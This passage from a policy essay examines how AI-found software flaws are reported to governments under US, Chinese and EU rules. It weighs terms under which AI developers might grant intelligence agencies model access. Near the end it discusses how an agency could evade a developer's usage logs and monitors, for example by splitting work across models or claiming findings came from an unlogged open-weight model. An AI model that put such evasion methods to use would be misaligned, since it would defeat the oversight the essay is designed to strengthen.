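Gold Eagle can't order anyone to repair a flaw. In VINCE, an analyst puts the finder in touch with the maker and helps them work together. A senior official told The Record that a team of government and industry engineers would also help prioritise and fix flaws.

Finally, the clearinghouse distributes the patch, or advice on reducing the danger, to government agencies and infrastructure operators. The official said that at launch, administrators were still creating a way to send out information about flaws without leaks.

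### Who can see the flaw before the patch

According to CERT/CC, everyone who joins a VINCE case can read its whole discussion, including earlier posts. The case page lists the participants, so the hospital's security firm would notice if the NSA joined openly. Somebody with access to the underlying database might not appear on the list. Steptoe writes that VINCE makes reported flaws public, but presumably means the notes that CERT/CC publishes at the end of a case.

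The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research and development center, a type of organisation that does long-term work for a government sponsor, in this case the Pentagon. K&L Gates points out that such centres must be independent and free from conflicts of interest, which is a good reason to trust them with other people's secrets. But they must also fully disclose their affairs to the sponsor, and it's unclear whether that includes details of individual flaws. CERT/CC's disclosure policy has in the past listed sponsors among those CERT/CC may tell about a flaw before publishing it.

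Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't name the participating companies or the infrastructure operators who would see findings. The announcement also didn't explain how long findings would stay inside the programme, or whether a software maker could warn its customers in the meantime. The law firm also asks whether Gold Eagle will pass on every flaw in the same way. If it won't, somebody has to decide which flaws to hold back, and the NSA might help decide.

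### Whether any rule stops an agency from using the report

The VEP offers little protection once the maker knows about a flaw, so it matters most for flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself. Officials told CyberScoop that the clearinghouse would use Mythos and other models to search for flaws, and an agency could ask the VEP's board to keep one of those flaws secret before anybody told the maker.

A better safeguard is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA but is a separate matter. The law encourages companies to share information about threats by protecting them from lawsuits and keeping what they share out of public-records requests. It also restricts the government. Under 6 U.S.C. § 1504(d)(5), federal agencies may use information they receive under the law "solely for" certain purposes:

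- protecting information systems, and the information on them, from threats or flaws
- identifying a flaw, or a cybersecurity threat and its source
- dealing with a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism
- dealing with a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, including computer fraud, spying and the theft of trade secrets

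The law covers information about vulnerabilities, and its list of permitted uses doesn't include ordinary foreign intelligence. If the hospital's report qualifies, the NSA can't use it to read a foreign ministry's mail just to learn its negotiating position. But if the NSA suspects the ministry of directing hackers against American hospitals, it could argue that breaking into the mail server would identify the source of a threat or protect the hospitals. The text of the law doesn't clearly rule out that use.

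The law also doesn't keep the report away from the NSA. The law's rapid-sharing system sends information to seven departments and offices, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The protection therefore depends on analysts using the report only as the law permits once they have read it. Inspectors general must report to Congress every two years on how agencies carry out the law, but they would struggle to catch an analyst who read about the mail-server flaw and then appeared to find it independently with an AI model.

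A Gold Eagle report may not qualify under the 2015 law. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending a flaw to a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government, or that it satisfies the law's other conditions. The best evidence that a report does qualify is that the senior administration official on the July press call said the law made Gold Eagle possible. The government would find it awkward to rely on the law to attract reports and then deny that the law's limits applied to those reports.

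The law is also temporary. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). After more short extensions and brief lapses, it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The official had warned that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress renewed the law only until December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending bill that Trump signed on September 2. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has repeatedly resisted extending the law without changes.

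The law's limits on how agencies use earlier reports would survive a lapse, because its expiry clause keeps its provisions in force for information already shared. A report that arrived during a gap wouldn't be covered by the legal protection or the limits on use.

A company could instead try to use the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme. Its statute bars federal officials from using qualifying submissions for other purposes without the submitter's written consent, with exceptions such as criminal investigations. More simply, Gold Eagle's terms could forbid every participating agency to use a report for espionage or attack. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contractual terms could protect participants if the 2015 law doesn't, but no such terms appear to be public.

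### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Security experts have mostly worried about whether Gold Eagle can do its job. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. The institute replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. This should help with sorting, but a person still has to persuade an overworked maintainer to fix the flaw. CISA is also losing experienced staff. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

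The delay also matters for security. If nobody contacts the maker until two months after a flaw is reported, the government knows about the open flaw all that time while the people who could fix it don't. The finder can avoid this by telling the maker directly.

Moussouris also called a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target" for hackers, who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand projects and companies to get the same information. Officials have said they want to distribute flaws without leaks, but haven't described how they protect the store. The NSA failed to keep EternalBlue secret, even though it had far more experience guarding such information than the Treasury has.

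Trust is another difficulty. Moussouris said researchers and software makers had built trust with CERT/CC over decades and had working relationships with CISA, but had neither with the Treasury. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might hesitate to report unpatched flaws because they didn't know what legal protection they would get. Neither mentioned that the NSA might use the flaws for hacking, but that would give companies another reason to hesitate.

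Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, saw no need for the government to get involved. Private alternatives already exist, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement such efforts, not replace them.

Some evidence supports Stamos's view. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large American companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't use Mythos. The Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Mosk didn't study Gold Eagle, and the Chinese firms worked under different disclosure rules. Still, a company like Microsoft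 evidently doesn't need a clearinghouse to find and fix flaws in its own code faster.

Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to small open-source projects have no known patch. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that confirmed reports, removed duplicates and got fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Much of that work can wait until a patch exists, so it doesn't require a large collection of unpatched flaws.

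There are no published results to settle the argument. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but no count of reports, confirmed flaws or patches appears to have been published since. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline at the start because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

### China's two-day rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, whether or not a patch exists. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, other than the product's maker.

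In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national computer emergency team. That team's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. The ministry's reporting form asked for the flaw's location in the code or a video demonstrating it, and had an optional field for uploading an exploit. That information would give an intelligence officer a good start on an attack.

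Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and thought the increase probably reflected the rules' first full year.

This is good evidence that reports can reach Chinese intelligence, but weaker evidence that the reported flaws are then used in attacks. Nobody has publicly matched a particular flaw reported under the rules to a later Chinese attack. The rise in zero-days could have other causes, such as more skilled hackers or better detection by companies like Microsoft. Outsiders also don't know how many companies comply, or how much detail their reports include.

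Public records wouldn't show whether an intelligence service had used a flaw for several weeks before the maker published it. This could have happened even though Mosk found no sign that China restricted publication after Project Glasswing began. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws, and the share that independent bodies published stayed the same.

Gold Eagle differs a great deal from the Chinese system. An American company can decline to report, and the 2015 law at least lists what agencies may do with information it covers. The comparison is still uncomfortable because in both countries the reporter has to trust the government about how it handles reports internally. A company that sells in both countries may also face the Chinese rule when an AI model finds hundreds of flaws in its products, and the two-day reporting deadline can pass long before the company has patched them.

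### The European reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, it has required makers to report flaws in their products when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The report goes through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

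In an open letter in October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to a draft of this duty. They warned that dozens of agencies would get access to a live database of unpatched flaws, and that governments could use it for intelligence or surveillance. They wanted the rules to ban such uses explicitly and not to require reporting a flaw until a patch was available.

The EU accepted neither proposal in full. The final law doesn't appear to explicitly ban offensive use, and makers must still report flaws they haven't patched. But the law lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on for good security reasons. In particularly sensitive cases, a maker can ask that ENISA receive only general information until the team releases the rest. The law's preamble also excludes flaws found through good-faith research from the reporting requirement, as the experts had wanted.

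These safeguards reduce the number of people who see a report, but they don't control what the first recipient does with it. That depends partly on the country. Sweden, for example, moved its National Cyber Security Centre into its signals intelligence agency in 2024. A signals intelligence agency that receives a report has the same conflict of interest as the NSA.

The EU duty is still much narrower than China's. If the hospital's security firm finds the mail-server flaw with a model and nobody has exploited it, the maker doesn't have to tell any European government. The duty could even make it harder for agencies to keep flaws secret. A maker that detects an intrusion usually can't tell who is behind it, so the NSA's use of a flaw might trigger a report to European governments.

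| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for makers of network products | Yes, for makers of most hardware and software with digital functions |
| Which flaws? | Those people choose to report | Any flaw in the maker's products | Those a malicious actor has exploited |
| First deadline | None | Two days | 24 hours |
| Who gets the report? | Gold Eagle or VINCE | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA |
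| Limit on offensive use | The 2015 law's list of purposes, where it applies | None apparent | No explicit ban, but some limits on sharing |

### Choosing whom to tell, and when

The hospital's security firm has three realistic choices. It can tell only the mail server's maker, tell the maker and Gold Eagle at the same time, or tell the maker first and Gold Eagle once there is a patch.

Telling only the maker exposes the flaw to the fewest people, and works well if the maker is competent and responds to reports. Governments may still find out, since the maker may have to report the flaw in China, or in Europe if somebody has exploited it. The firm also has no help if the maker ignores the report or if other companies have copied the faulty code into their own products.

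Those are good reasons to tell the clearinghouse immediately. Lorenc expects people to turn to it when they know a flaw "needs national coordination", though not as their first stop. Evidence of an attack is an even better reason, because hospitals may be able to turn off the vulnerable feature while they wait for a patch. The firm could still limit its report to the product's name, the flaw's severity and a workaround, and give the exploit only to the maker. It could also report anonymously through VINCE, which would protect its identity but wouldn't stop anybody from using the flaw.

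If the patch takes two weeks, an early report means the government knows about the flaw for two weeks before anyone can fix it. Waiting to report until the patch is out avoids this. An agency could still use the flaw against organisations that were slow to install the patch, but so could anyone else, and defenders would have a fix available. The clearinghouse could still do the work that experts valued most, making sure that hospitals hear about the patch and understand why it's urgent.

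It therefore seems best to tell the mail server's maker about the flaw first and Gold Eagle after the patch, since the maker is responsive and there is no sign of an attack. An AI developer with thousands of findings has even more reason to wait, because sending them all at once would give the government a current list of open flaws in much of the world's software. The developer could make exceptions one at a time, for instance when a maintainer asks for help or stops replying.

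## Deciding whether to grant access, and on what terms

An agency that has the model can find flaws without anyone sending them. The developer, or whoever else controls the model, can refuse access, grant it unconditionally, or attach terms. The case for access is strongest when the agency wants to test the government's own networks, and weakest when it wants to search software that hospitals and foreign ministries also run. Sensible terms would let the agency test the government's networks freely and make sure that software makers hear about the flaws it finds in their products.

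### The case for access

The NSA has to defend classified networks that few outsiders are allowed to examine. Mythos found flaws in some classified systems within hours, according to the official whose account Constantin relayed, and a foreign intruder with a similar model might find the same ones. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI will strengthen defenders only if government, companies and non-profit groups adopt these tools quickly and deliberately. That is a good reason to give the model to the NSA's testers, but it doesn't show that the agency's hackers need it too.

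The agency also has rare skill and has used it to get serious flaws fixed. In January 2020 Microsoft patched CVE-2020-0601, a flaw the NSA had reported in how Windows checked digital certificates, which identify who made a program or runs a website. Windows compared a certificate's public key with one it trusted but didn't check all the mathematical parameters behind it. An attacker could choose parameters that produced a working private key, then sign malware so it seemed to come from a trusted company. Unusually, the NSA let Microsoft credit it publicly.

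In April 2021 the NSA reported four flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. The worst let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. An intelligence agency could have found many uses for such a flaw, so the NSA does sometimes give up something valuable. Chinese hackers had broken into tens of thousands of Exchange servers through other flaws only weeks before, which may have made the danger hard to ignore. Microsoft had also found two of the four flaws itself, so at least those two would not have stayed secret for long.

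A list of reported flaws can't show which flaws the agency kept to itself, or how long it waited to report the others. In October 2022 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows printing that the NSA had reported. Microsoft revealed in 2024 that Russian military hackers had been using that flaw since at least June 2020. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA discovered the flaw by catching the Russians, which would be a success for its defensive side, or had known about it for longer.

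Rivals' use of AI for hacking is another reason to grant access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents for tasks ranging from scouting networks to stealing data. Their tools seem somewhat worse than the best American ones. Mosk cites a test of exploit development on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Mosk also cites a British finding that leading Chinese models perform like American ones released four to seven months earlier.

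Such a short lag supports both sides of the argument. The NSA has to adopt new models quickly. But it also can't expect a flaw it finds today to stay beyond its rivals' reach for long, so those few months are the best time to get it repaired.

### The case against access

The main worry is that the agency will keep the flaws it finds secret. Supporters can answer that the VEP already covers new flaws, and that a faster tool should produce more reports to software makers as well as more exploits. That may be true, but the last public count of disclosures is for fiscal 2023, before any of these models existed. An agency that wants outsiders to accept this answer would have to publish newer numbers.

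Software makers and foreign users may also lose trust in the developer. A German hospital that uses Claude might reasonably wonder whether Claude's developer is helping the NSA break into the hospital's mail server. Members of Project Glasswing share findings with one another, and a company might share less if it knows an intelligence agency is in the group. One counterargument is that people already know governments hack, and Microsoft still accepts reports from the NSA. The EU's cybersecurity agency joined Glasswing in June, two months after Axios reported that the NSA had access, so that news didn't deter every foreign body. But the reports about offensive use appeared only around the time the agency joined, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on trust.

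The most direct objection to early access is that an agency can use a head start meant for repairs to launch attacks. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* favours early access because it can "buy defenders time to prepare", but an agency collecting ways into foreign networks isn't using that time for defence. A developer can reduce the problem by giving software makers access before the agency, or at least on the same day.

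That would help Microsoft more than it helps a small open-source project. Mosk looked at independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code, and found that after the launch they reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. Still, the researchers seem to have moved to software whose makers didn't have Mythos, and an offensive team looking for flaws that will stay unfixed would have the same reason to move.

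### What early access did for companies

Mosk's November 2026 study is the best evidence so far of what a head start achieves when the recipients want to fix their software. It compares 13 organisations that had early access (Glasswing's twelve launch members, plus IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that couldn't get it, because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models. The main analysis covers the six months before the April launch and the six months from it, using this equation:

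log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws that became public in a firm's products in a given month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect removes changes that affected all firms. β measures the extra growth at firms that had access. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Each Glasswing firm had averaged 29 disclosures a month before the launch, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month.

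The rise looks genuine. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. The flaws that each company's own staff found rose from about four a month to 32. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so companies weren't just publishing old findings. High-impact flaws rose at least as fast as the rest.

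The size of the effect is less certain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access to Mythos in June. The estimates against Chinese firms were also smaller in April and May, so the gap between the two comparisons is narrower over the same months than in the headline numbers.

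The companies show no sign yet of beating attackers to flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure stayed about the same, though Mosk points out that hackers had probably developed most of those attacks before the launch. The study also counts only published flaws. Its estimates imply only around 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month.

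The companies had little reason to hide flaws in their own products, so the results don't predict what the NSA would do, but they do suggest a test. If a dual-mission agency uses the model mainly for defence, makers should be crediting it with reporting many more flaws than before. If the number doesn't rise, that wouldn't prove the agency is withholding flaws, because it might be reporting them anonymously or testing only classified systems. But an agency that cites its defensive work when asking for access could let makers publish how many flaws it reports.

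### What the developers' policies allow

Anthropic's current rules took effect on November 12, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from creating malware, and from looking for or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's permission. An agency could install the mail server on its own machine and search it for flaws, because the policy permits research on systems the customer owns. The agency would violate the policy by breaking into the foreign ministry's server, but not by keeping the flaw secret, since the policy doesn't require customers to tell software makers what they find.

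Anthropic's policy also allows contracts with some governments to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The NSA's legal authorities include hacking foreign systems, so a tailored contract could permit that. The NSA presumably has such a contract if the Financial Times's account of offensive plans, relayed by Tom's Hardware, is right.

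In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations". That ban was still open to dispute, because an agency acting under its own country's law might not consider its operations malicious. The current policy is less specific and doesn't list any bans that every government contract must keep.

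*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and oversight rules. OpenAI's three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, but do not mention hacking.

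OpenAI added in March that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That would be a clear refusal for now, but it appears in the company's description, not in the contract language it published. The exclusion may not cover Cyber Command, which is a military command. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

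The government wanted Anthropic to give it the same freedom. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, officials insisted that a private company has no right to dictate how the government conducts national security operations. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi calls the "all lawful use" wording highly unusual.

The officials have a point, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But a supplier that sets terms for its own product isn't running the operation, and the government can use another supplier. Demanding a contract for all lawful uses is also a particularly bad fit for vulnerabilities, because American law can allow the NSA both to keep the mail-server flaw secret and to use it against the ministry. Such a contract would rule out almost any promise to get the flaw fixed.

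### Partnership with safeguards

Some people who want American agencies to use AI for hacking also want limits. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Bearman (2026), a researcher at IAPS, argues that government and industry must create appropriate safeguards if the United States is to take the lead in AI cyber operations. Bearman treats safeguards as part of building an offensive capability, whereas a critic might use them to prevent one.

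The article came out on August 27, the same month as a presidential memorandum that opens such operations to the private sector. Bearman describes a programme in which authorised companies could carry out surveillance and other operations in networks. According to CEPA, a think tank, the memorandum covers vetted American companies and foreign criminal organisations, and the government must approve every operation in writing. CEPA sees value in the principle that the government can draw on private capabilities while authority and accountability stay public.

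Partnership is probably the most realistic position for a developer whose government will get a similar model anyway. By cooperating, the developer can ask for conditions that it couldn't ask for otherwise. But requiring written approval for each operation, which controls whom a company may spy on, doesn't ensure that the software's maker learns about the flaw used. A developer whose engineers help prepare attacks may also find it awkward to complain about them. The safeguards would work better if someone outside the partnership checked them.

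### Seven possible terms

Refusing access would deny the agency a head start with one model, which is a real but limited loss. On the test that Mosk cites, the best model from another American developer scored 40.7, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, and Axios reports that Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between models. An agency could also get around a refusal by having a contractor, or a civilian body with access, run the search. Refusal may hurt the testers of classified networks most. A developer could instead refuse early access but let the agency's defenders apply later, perhaps through a tiered scheme like the one Lawfare describes at OpenAI for qualifying defenders.

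Limiting access to the defensive arm stops the agency's hackers from running the model, but not from learning what it finds. A manager could obey the rule and still pass them the testers' list of vulnerabilities, especially in an agency where one person leads both sides. The temptation will be strong, because AI tools are becoming essential to both offensive and defensive operations, as Charles Moore, a former deputy head of Cyber Command, said in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. The rule should therefore also limit who may receive the findings.

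Limiting the agency to a list of named targets keeps it from searching whatever software foreign governments use. But if the list names products, the agency can include a mail server because some American office runs it, then look for flaws to use against a foreign ministry that runs it too. If the list names particular US government networks, the search is more clearly defensive, though any flaw found there may also exist in the ministry's network.

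The most direct safeguard against an agency keeping flaws to itself is a duty to report every finding to the software's maker within a fixed time. An agency could evade this duty by delaying confirmation of a flaw, sending a report too vague to act on, or using the flaw until the last day. Reporting everything can also overwhelm maintainers, and Aspen Digital lists their capacity among the current limits on repair. The duty should therefore cover only confirmed flaws, with a separate deadline for confirming them. Its big advantage over the other terms is that the maker knows when each report arrived, so half of the evidence of compliance is outside the agency's control.

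Some flaws may be worth keeping secret for a while, and a rule with no exceptions would give the agency a strong reason to cheat. The developer could allow an exception if someone outside the agency approves it and the approval has an expiry date. The expiry date prevents the agency from keeping a flaw secret for years because nobody reconsidered it. The approval requirement becomes a formality if the approver always agrees or if approvals renew automatically. The approver's record of refusals would be the best sign of whether the requirement limits what the agency keeps secret.

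Logs held by the developer make misuse easier to discover, though they don't prevent it by themselves. They work fairly well on ordinary commercial services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking, surveillance and other operations that the company detected and disrupted over eight months. Only one of the cases involved its Mythos-class models or Fable, and that was an attempt to copy a model. But an agency could keep misuse out of the developer's logs by using the developer's model only for harmless work and another model for the rest. It could also submit pieces of code without revealing where they came from.

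On a classified network, logs help only if the developer runs the service there with cleared staff. OpenAI's agreement comes close to this, with a cloud service in classified environments, safety software that OpenAI runs, and cleared engineers. But software that looks for breaches of three red lines isn't designed to flag hacking if hacking isn't one of them.

In a post quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that people's safety shouldn't depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". That is a good argument for auditors who work for neither. With security clearances, they can compare the model's logs with the agency's reports to vendors and with the exploits its hackers use. The auditors need to choose which cases they review, because the agency could otherwise show them only its procedures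 and a few cases it had picked.

Random checks are more likely to catch frequent violations than rare ones. If 1% of the agency's runs broke the rules, a random check of 200 runs would have about an 87% chance of including at least one violation. If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to 18%. Auditors should therefore also specifically check runs on products that foreign targets use.

| Term | Evidence of a breach | Does it work on a classified network? |
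|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Agency work on a contractor's or another body's account | Yes, as long as no copy of the model gets in |
| Defensive arm only | Hackers on the user list, or exploits that match the testers' findings | Partly; account limits work, but only an auditor could notice shared results |
| Named targets | Code or network addresses in the logs that aren't on the list | Yes, if software blocks other targets and an auditor reads the logs |
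| Report every finding | A long gap between the model's output and the maker's receipt | Partly; the receipt is outside, but the output is inside |
| Outside approval and an expiry date | A flaw in use with no current approval | Yes, if the approver has clearance |
| Developer-held logs | Forbidden requests, or unexplained gaps in the record | Only if the developer runs the service there with cleared staff |
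| Cleared auditors | Records that contradict each other, or that the agency can't produce | Yes |

The reporting duty, outside approval and cleared auditors seem the best combination. Reporting gets flaws fixed, outside approval gives the agency a legitimate way to ask for an exception, and the auditors make both harder to fake. Limits on users and targets are useful additions, but on their own they are too easy to get around.

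### Draft terms for the mail server

An agreement that combined these terms might look like this:

1. Only the agency's defensive staff may use the model, and only on government systems or on copies of software that the government runs.
2. The server that runs the model numbers and records every run automatically. Each day the agency sends an outside inspector a hash of the log, which is a short code that changes if anyone later edits the file.
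3. Within 30 days of the model's report, the agency confirms each finding, rejects it or hands it to CISA.
4. The agency tells the maker about a confirmed flaw within seven days, whatever the agreement's confidentiality clause requires.
5. An official outside the agency and the Pentagon may approve a delay of 30 days and extend it twice. The approval ends at once if anybody else finds the flaw, or when the developer releases the model generally.
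6. Cleared auditors may see the logs, the reports to makers and the hackers' list of exploits. They publish yearly totals.
7. The developer may withdraw the model if the agency refuses an audit or repeatedly misses deadlines.

The hash lets the inspector hold evidence from a classified network without learning anything secret. It can't reveal a run that the server never recorded, so the runs need numbers and the agency shouldn't be able to turn off the recording.

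The agreement should also specify which version of the government's rules applies. OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so that later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. A developer could tie its agreement to the 2017 VEP charter in the same way.

Suppose the agency's testers run the model on a copy of the mail server on a Monday night. By morning the model has found the flaw and written the exploit, and the log has recorded both before anyone has decided what to do with them. The testers confirm the flaw on Wednesday, so the agency must tell the maker by the following Wednesday. If the maker then needs the average two weeks, the patch comes out a little over three weeks after the discovery. Both hospitals and the foreign ministry can then start installing it.

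The agency might ask to read the ministry's mail first. It would have to show the outside official why it needs this flaw and why it can't get the intelligence another way. Approval would let its hackers use that flaw but not the model. The official should also hear from someone who speaks for the hospitals, such as the health department, because the hospitals would be at risk without knowing it.

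The size of that risk depends on how fast others are searching. If they find half of the remaining flaws every six months, the chance that somebody else finds this flaw is about 11% in 30 days and 29% in 90. If they find only 20% a year, the chance is about 2% in 30 days and 5% in 90. Ninety days is a fairly long time to leave hospitals exposed if AI has made rediscovery as fast as the Linux maintainers' experience suggests, and the official should want a better reason for each extension.

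An agency could still cheat if a tester told a hacker about the flaw and the hacker then claimed to have found it with an open-weight model that keeps no logs. Auditors would notice that the exploit appeared soon after the testers' finding, which would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything. The reporting deadline would still limit the damage, because an agency that reported the flaw on time could use it for only a few weeks before the patch.

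A developer can threaten to withdraw the model, and withdrawal can happen quickly. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June, Defense One reported. Two things limit the threat, however. A copy on the agency's own machines might keep running, and the Pentagon could retaliate, as it did after its earlier quarrel with Anthropic. The agreement should therefore require a licence that stops the software unless the developer renews it.

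The government may reject some of these terms because it demands permission for all lawful uses. The developer could give up the limits on users and targets if it had to, because the agency could get around them anyway, but it should keep the reporting deadline and the audits. If the agency won't accept those, the developer would do better to give the model to the mail server's maker first and let the agency wait for the general release.
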